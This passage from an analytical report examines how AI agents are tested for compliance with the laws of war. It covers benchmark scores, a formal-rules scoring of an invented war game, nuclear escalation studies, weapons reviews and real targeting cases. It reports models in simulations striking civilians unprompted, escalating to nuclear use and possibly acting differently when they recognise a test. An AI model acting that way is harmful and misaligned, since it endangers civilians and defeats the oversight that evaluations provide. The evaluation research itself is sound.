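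Even the best score is less reassuring than it looks, because it is per constraint, not per plan. If a plan must respect five constraints and a model has an independent 92 per cent chance of getting each one right, only 66 per cent of its plans will be fully lawful.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models break rules mainly because they fail to notice them, since models that mentioned more of the relevant constraints also complied more. But this is a correlation across nine models, and a stronger model is likely both to mention more constraints and to comply more. A more direct test would be to count how many of the unlawful plans mentioned the rule they broke. Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, so failing to notice rules is probably part of the problem.

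The judges need checking too. On a sample of 27 scenarios, five models using the checklists agreed with human experts 88.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 71.1 per cent when they relied on their own legal judgement. The reported error rates fit only if 13 of the 27 plans were lawful and 14 were not. If so, DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the three judges, flagged one lawful plan as a violation and missed three of the 14 real violations. A panel of judges with similar error rates would overstate compliance. All three judges were also among the nine models tested, so each helped to grade its own plans. Li and colleagues date their tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5.4 until March. The broad gap between large and small models is probably real, but the exact scores need independent replication.

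Other tests measure whether a model will refuse an openly unlawful request. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave eight models 322 requests for help violating the laws of war, such as advice on attacking civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of them, and GPT-4o refused over 98 per cent. Yet in Drinkall's simulation GPT-4o chose to strike civilians in about a third of the runs without being asked. Refusing unlawful requests is evidently a poor predictor of what a model will order when it is in command. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests accuracy and refusal with 519 prompts based on American military law, rules of engagement and ethics regulations, so its results may also be a poor guide to how a model will act in command.

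Refusals may not reflect legal judgement. In Li and colleagues' tests, the three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario from the former Soviet region, although the violence and legal problems were comparable.

### A war-game log in the war model

A tester could use a formal institutional model to score such games without fixing the status of every target in advance. The invented log below involves two countries, Green and Orange, with each move matched by hand to an observable event in the Bath war model. The last column uses the second repair sketched earlier, which counts a shot as murder unless the shooter and the target are both fighters and their countries are at war. The tester has entered both standing armies as fighters at the start, and the hospital's patients are civilians.

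| Move in the log | Event | Original war model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange flies bombers low over Green's capital | provoke | no violation | Green gains permission to start a war |
| Green calls up its reserves | callup | no effect | the reservists become fighters |
| Green declares war | startwar | war begins | war begins, with permission |
| Green bombs an Orange airbase | shoot | **violation and murder** | lawful |
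| Green calls up more reservists | callup | conscription takes effect | they become fighters |
| Green bombs an Orange hospital | shoot | lawful | **murder** |
| The two countries agree a truce | declaretruce | peace | peace |
| Orange shells a Green border post | shoot | **violation and murder** | **murder** |

The original model gives the wrong result for both bombings. It classifies the attack on the airbase as a violation because Green's peacetime call-up had no effect, and the attack on the hospital as permitted because its shots have no targets.

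Both models find two unlawful shots, so a tester who compared only the totals would conclude that the models agreed. A report on such a test should list the violations, not just count them.

An escalation score for the same log would rise when the bombing began and fall at the truce. Bombing the hospital would score differently from bombing the airbase only if the score's designer had rated one as more severe.

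Matching actions to events is manageable in a game with a fixed menu. Somebody has to decide only once which event each of Drinkall's 30 actions represents, and a lawyer can check the list in an afternoon. The modeller can then add a fluent for the military use of a target. Moving fighter jets to the commercial airport would switch it on, and from then on the model could treat the airport as a lawful target. Unlike a fixed label, the model's verdict would depend on what had happened in that run.

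### Ambiguous moves, missing facts and faulty rules

The first row of the log requires a legal judgement. If the tester classifies the flight over the capital as a routine patrol rather than a provocation, Green has no permission to start a war and the repaired model finds a third violation. A cyberattack on a power grid is harder to classify, since it isn't obviously a shot, a provocation or the start of a war. Testers should therefore run the log under every reasonable reading and report the range of results.

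Simultaneous moves are also a problem, because an institutional model takes one event at a time. In Payne's games both sides move together, and in Drinkall's all six nations act within the same turn. Suppose the truce and the shelling of the border post fall in the same turn. The shelling is murder if the tester enters the truce first, but lawful under both versions of the model if the tester enters the shelling first.

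The repaired model treats a person as a civilian unless something makes him a fighter, which matches the legal rule for people whose status is in doubt. But the log doesn't record who belongs to the standing armies, and if the tester forgets to enter them, the model classifies the attack on the airbase as murder. The model also lets only surrender end a soldier's status as a fighter, so it would wrongly approve the bombing if the hospital were full of wounded Orange soldiers. It needs another rule that ends this status when a soldier is too badly wounded to fight.

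In Payne's simulations, GPT-5.2 twice began an all-out nuclear war through accidents, but it never chose to start one. A tester should record the order and the result as separate events so that the log shows both what the agent chose and what happened. The law also distinguishes what a commander intended from what went wrong.

When an agent writes its plans in ordinary language, as in *WARBENCH*, a person or a program has to translate them into events. A second language model could do this, but its mistakes would add up. A translator that is 99 per cent accurate on each move would get a whole run of 252 moves right only about 8 per cent of the time. An early mistake can also invalidate the rest of the run. For example, if the translator misses the declaration of war, every later shot counts as murder.

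Language models can also mistranslate the rules themselves. Under the laws of war, a hospital loses its protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts such as firing at troops, but only after a warning has gone unheeded. A modeller might write:

```
lostprotection(H) when misused(H), warned(H);
bomb(H) generates warcrime(H) if medical(H), not lostprotection(H);
```

Suppose a language model translates the legal text and leaves out `warned(H)`. The result looks sensible and would give the right answer for most logs. It would fail only when an army bombed a misused hospital without warning, which could be the case that matters. A search for traces in which somebody bombs an unwarned hospital without triggering a violation would find the mistake, but only if the tester thought to run it.

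Li and colleagues found that language models judged the plans much better when human experts had written the checklist. This suggests a sensible division of labour. Lawyers and modellers could write the formal rules, and a language model could answer narrow factual questions about the log, such as whether Green warned the hospital. The solver would then derive the verdict, and people could check a sample of the language model's answers.

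### Giving the agent access to the rules

So far the rules have been used only after the game. A designer can also let the agent consult them during play by connecting it to a norm engine, a program that works out what formal rules imply, such as an eFLINT interpreter. Mohajeri Parizi's advisors do this for agents with hand-written plans, and a language model could replace those plans.

In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) gave language-model agents a related module for identifying which institution a group follows, though without a formal engine. Each agent joins a group that harvests fruit, where one or more institutions declare which behaviour is acceptable. The agent must learn from the others which institution they follow, then weigh the likely sanctions before it acts. Agents with the module identified the authoritative institution faster than agents without it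 and were better at ignoring an institution that nobody obeyed.

Learning from companions which institutions have authority is useful in an orchard, but it could be disastrous in an army. If a unit routinely ignores the laws of war and punishes anyone who objects, an agent that learns this way will conclude that those laws have no authority. A designer would have to make some institutions binding whatever the rest of the group does.

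*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces MAC-Bench, which tests language-model agents in situations where finishing the task conflicts with following the rules. The benchmark includes attempts to persuade the agents to break rules, and it audits the full trace of their actions because a final result can look compliant even if the agent broke a rule along the way. MAC-Bench is not about war, but its approach would suit a war game well. The agent would be given a military objective that it could reach sooner by breaking a rule, and evaluators would inspect every step.

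For military use, *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a legal interlock, which denies any engagement outside the mission plan, and a record of who authorised each engagement. The commander and the legal officer still judge distinction and proportionality, though software may inform them. This avoids relying on an engine for judgements it can't make reliably. But it also means the interlock won't block an attack on a hospital if the plan lists it as a target, so a person has to catch the mistake.

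### Answers that change with the question

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested how stable such choices are. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Eight models answered each version of every scenario five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 responses. On the escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24 per cent of these questions, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others, so a single run is weak evidence of how a model behaves.

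The country a model advised affected its answers more than the wording of the prompt did. Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear threats and strikes was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Extra sentences about national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised this share by at most 8 percentage points for any model. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries bias, because real states have different nuclear policies. When the model advised China, for example, a quarter of the answers they reviewed cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

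The language of the prompt can change the result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models the same nine rounds of a worsening crisis and asked them for the tenth and last decision. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. This difference is hard to excuse as sensitivity to context, because the legality of a strike doesn't depend on the language used to plan it.

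The rules of the game also affect how much the results mean. In that crisis, only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them eliminates the opponent and ends the game, so nobody can retaliate. Similarly, in Payne's deadline games, a model that is losing on the last turn faces no later consequences. A tester could add a random chance that the game continues, or make the model play another ten turns in the aftermath.

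Repeated chances to use nuclear weapons explain some of the difference between studies. Jensen and colleagues' models chose actual nuclear use in under 2 per cent of their answers about escalation, while most of the sides in Payne's games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, used nuclear weapons at some point. A 2 per cent chance in each of 16 independent turns would give a 28 per cent chance of at least one use, which is far above 2 per cent but well below the 64 to 86 per cent that Payne found. The models, the opponents and the pressure to win presumably account for the rest.

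### Menus that invite violence

Drinkall acknowledges that a menu in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged the models to attack. In a real crisis a government can also wait, consult its allies or ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues tested whether a fixed menu skews answers by rerunning some questions with the option "None of the above". Models chose it in 19 per cent of the answers about escalation and 39 per cent of the others. The original menu had distorted some answers, but not most of them. In 28 of the 40 cases, at least one of two expert reviewers matched the model's own proposal to its usual answer from the original menu. Of the other 12 proposals, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force.

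Payne's results also suggest that the menu of actions alone does not explain the models' choices. Payne's menu included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model used any of them in 21 games.

A bigger gap is that neither Drinkall nor Jensen and colleagues had human players, so their results rank the models against one another but don't show whether officers would have done better. Drinkall mentions Emery's hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted war games push people towards nuclear use too, because the players don't feel the human suffering. If so, some of the escalation comes from the format of the games. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

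### Old models and models that recognise a test

Newer versions have replaced all three of Drinkall's models, and the exact rates should not be applied to the new ones. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that newer models still tend to escalate. An army also won't always use the latest model. It may want one that runs on a vehicle without a network connection, and models of that kind did worst in *WARBENCH*. Engineers often compress such models by storing their internal numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues did this to Llama-3.2-3B, its compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. The tester therefore has to examine the exact version the army will use, including any compression and military training.

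A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. War games contain clues, such as countries called Alpha and Beta and a numbered list of actions. The model might behave better than in real use because the test looks like a safety check, or worse because it treats the war as a game in which nobody dies. Neither Drinkall nor Jensen and colleagues list this as a limitation.

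There is some evidence that presentation matters in this way. The study that compared languages used a long crisis partly because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Li and colleagues addressed a related problem, that a model might recognise the historical battle behind a scenario and repeat what it had read. They prompted the models with the opening of each scenario and discarded any scenario that a model could complete from memory. For the open models they also used a statistical test for memorised text. These checks guard against remembered battles, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested when the scenario is new to it.

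A tester could present the same decision twice, once as an obvious war game and once as routine staff work with realistic maps, messages and paperwork, and compare the violations. If a model spares a hospital in the war game but bombs it in the staff work, its good record in war games is not a reliable guide to how it would act outside them. If it spares the hospital both times, the tester has learned less, because the model may have recognised the staff work as a test too.

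## Weapons reviews and records of real use

Before an army uses a new weapon, its government should check that the weapon is lawful and works as intended. Once the weapon is in service, its records may show what it did. Reviews and records both concern the real weapon, so they are better evidence of its conduct in war than a game between language models. Formal models of the rules could contribute to both, but neither the main treaty rule on weapons reviews nor the American directive on autonomous weapons requires such models.

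### The duty to review a new weapon

Under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers usually take "use" to mean normal or expected use, so the state need not consider every way a soldier might misuse the weapon. Each state chooses how to conduct the review and may keep the result secret. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

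The reviewing lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans lasers designed to blind, and whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering or is indiscriminate by nature. Bruun and colleagues explain that a weapon is prohibited if its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.

States disagree about what "specific" means for a weapon that hunts for anything matching a stored profile. Some accept a class of targets, such as every tank of a certain model, while others insist on one particular target. A modeller would have to choose between two rules:

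```
directed(W, X) when matches(X, profile(W));
directed(W, X) when chosen(X, user(W));
```

Suppose a commander releases a drone over a valley to destroy any enemy tank it finds. Its attacks on tanks are directed at specific objectives under the first rule but not under the second, because the commander did not choose any of the tanks. Writing both rules formally shows how many attacks depend on the choice between them, but doesn't settle which rule is right.

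Autonomous weapons are also harder to review because their behaviour depends on their surroundings. A lawyer can approve a rifle without knowing where soldiers will fire it, since the soldier distinguishes fighters from civilians. A weapon that selects its own targets has to make part of that distinction itself. In the invented village with few fighters, 72 per cent of the people the classifier flagged were civilians. On a front line with 900 fighters among 1,000 adults, the same classifier would flag 855 fighters and 5 civilians, so under 1 per cent of the people flagged would be civilians. A reviewer could reasonably approve the weapon for the front line and reject it for the village, even though the software and its laboratory score are the same.

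### The American directive

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). On 5 June 2026, the president ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon had still not released the new version late that month, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays Washington Post reporting. The requirements below come from the 2023 text.

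Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. They must confirm that lawyers have completed a preliminary review before development and a full review before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from senior approval, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive senior approval in cases of urgent military need.

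Testers must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request more input from the operator. Testers must also analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour. The weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the earlier approval covers. This partly addresses the problem of the village and the front line, if someone notices the change.

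The directive requires the Pentagon to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but sets no maximum error rate, leaving officials to establish the thresholds. It defines an unintended engagement mainly by what the commander or operator wanted. If a commander orders a strike on a hospital and the weapon hits it precisely, the attack is unlawful but doesn't count as unintended. The directive doesn't permit the strike, because it separately requires commanders to follow the law of war, but a test that counts only unintended engagements would record it as a success.

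ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 to speed up reviews of weapons that bring down drones. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the required information, and approvers must use existing test results from other parts of the department. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids duplicated work, but it could also prevent a new review when a system moves from a desert base to a city airport, if officials don't treat the move as a material change.

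### Checking the law alongside the machine

The directive comes closest to formal modelling when it covers software changes. Testers should use modelling and simulation whenever feasible, and they have to identify any new operating states. A change to the "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move between operating states, may require a new test of the whole system. The matrix resembles the table of four situations in the Bath war model, although that table describes the rules rather than the machine.

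A tester could run the two together. Suppose an invented drone may fire if its commander has authorised an attack and it has received no news of a truce. Its orders also forbid firing once a truce is in force. The test involves four events: authorise, losecontact, truce and fire. They can come in 24 different orders, and only one produces a forbidden shot:

authorise, losecontact, truce, fire

The drone fires because news of the truce never reaches it. An analyst who looked only at the drone would see a valid authorisation followed by an attack on the intended target. A range test would miss the problem unless somebody thought to declare a truce while the drone was out of contact, but an exhaustive search would find it.

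The designers could make the authorisation lapse ten minutes after contact is lost. This would limit the danger to truces that begin within those ten minutes, but the enemy could then disarm the drone by jamming its radio for longer than that. The search can't determine which risk is worse, but reviewers can use it to put a precise question to the commanders.

Bruun and colleagues recommend that states discuss the law through specific scenarios, because the legal answer often depends on context. A formal model would suit these discussions because lawyers could agree on one scenario and have a computer generate variants, including ones no delegation had considered.

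### The United Nations talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the existing laws of war apply to them. States have discussed new rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The Convention's group of government experts agreed on a final report on 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report sets out "elements for an instrument". In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged governments to turn these elements into a binding protocol.

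According to the Washington Post's account, as IANS relays it, the United States and Russia had by then forced the removal of several safeguards from the text, including a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected. The text also lost its references to traceability and explainability. Traceability matters for testing because nobody can establish whether a strike broke a rule without a record of how the strike came about.

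The parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

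### A jet that a computer took for a missile

In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The case is much older than today's AI systems, but a British board of inquiry examined it in detail. The board found that the battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired after receiving no reply to the electronic signal used to check whether an aircraft is friendly.

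The board judged that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The board also cited the crew's training, the battery's poor communications with other units and a probable failure of the jet's identification equipment.

A formal model could replay this case. It would classify the shot as permitted self-defence if the tester entered the target as an incoming missile, and as forbidden if the tester entered it as a friendly aircraft. Neither result alone would show what caused the deaths. For that, the tester has to compare what the computer reported with what was in the sky, which the inquiry could do because it had evidence of both.

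Mistakenly killing one's own side isn't in itself a war crime, so the case provides little evidence about compliance with the laws of war. It does show how a human decision can depend on a machine's label. A crew-supervised battery that protects a base from missiles would probably be exempt from the senior approval that the current American directive requires.

### Disputed lists and an open investigation

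The record of Israel's Lavender system, which the army used in Gaza, is much less settled. The main account comes from journalists at +972 Magazine and Local Call, who interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in 2024. The officers said the software had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and was wrong in about one case in ten. They also said staff sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. If the first two figures are right, the software wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people.

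The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides accept that the army had a data tool, but they dispute whether it identified militants and how carefully people checked its output. Prompt Media cautions against treating such tools as autonomous weapons, since they help identify targets but do not carry out attacks.

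A log could settle this factual dispute if it recorded, for each name, what the software reported, what other evidence the analyst opened, how long the analyst took and who approved the strike. Without those entries, a model's verdict would depend on whether it used the officers' account or the army's.

A strike in the Iranian city of Minab hit an elementary school beside a naval base and killed an estimated 120 children. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon announced an investigation, but doesn't connect the strike with AI. IANS separately relays reports that a chatbot helped pick targets in Iran. Together, these reports don't establish that software chose the school, so a tester should leave the field for software's role blank until an investigator determines what it was.

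### What a log would have to record

A video of a missile hitting a truck records an observable event. To replay the event under the laws of war, a model needs more:

| Entry | What the model needs it for |
|---|---|
| who approved the strike, who operated the weapon, and which software version it ran | attributing a violation to a person and repeating the test on the same program |
| what the target was, both as the sensors reported it and as investigators later found it | separating a forbidden attack from a mistaken one |
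| what each person knew, and when | judging the decision by the information available |
| the orders and rules of engagement in force | deciding which permissions and obligations applied |
| the expected civilian harm and military advantage, and the alternatives considered | checking proportionality and precautions |
| the time of each event, on synchronised clocks | putting the events in the right order |

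An invented case shows why the log has to record each person's knowledge separately. At 14:02 a headquarters learns that a truck on its target list is carrying civilians. A drone operator, who has no reason to doubt the target, strikes the truck at 14:07, and the warning doesn't reach him until 14:09.

A modeller could write the duty to call off an unlawful attack like this:

```
warn(X) initiates aware(X);
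warn(hq) initiates obl(cancel, strike(op), failedtocancel);
strike(X) generates unlawfulstrike(X) if aware(X);
```

The strike generates `failedtocancel` for the headquarters, because the deadline arrived before any cancellation. It does not generate `unlawfulstrike(op)`, because the operator was not yet aware. If the log recorded only that "the army" knew at 14:02, the model would wrongly attribute a violation to the operator as well.

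Accurate clocks matter just as much. If the drone's clock runs six minutes fast, the strike happened at 14:01, before anybody had received the warning, and the model should report no violation. Even with accurate clocks, somebody would have to decide whether the headquarters could feasibly have stopped the attack in five minutes. Records of its radio traffic would help, but the three rules above treat every failure to cancel as a breach, even if cancelling wasn't feasible.

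The log should also include failed attempts to fire, such as any the drone made at the truck before the operator approved the attack.

### Why outsiders rarely see the records

Armies have understandable reasons to keep weapon logs secret. A full log would reveal what their sensors can detect, where their intelligence comes from and how an enemy might fool the weapon. It could also be evidence against the people who ordered the strike. Some logs may not survive, since a drone that explodes on its target destroys its memory, and jamming can prevent it from transmitting the data first.

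The rules may also be withheld from the public. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not released the new version, although it is unclassified. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the only public edition dates from 2018. An outside modeller would therefore have to guess at part of the current procedure, even with a complete record of events.

The American directive requires technologies and data sources that are "auditable by" relevant personnel, but it gives the public no access. The military itself may not collect the data. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*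 (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so they may still add monitoring.

For now, journalists and human rights groups mostly work from videos, wreckage and witnesses. This evidence can show that a strike happened and who died, but seldom what the operator saw on the screen. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) adds that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in an attack. With only such evidence to enter into a formal model, an investigator can identify a civilian death but usually cannot determine whether anyone broke a rule by causing it.
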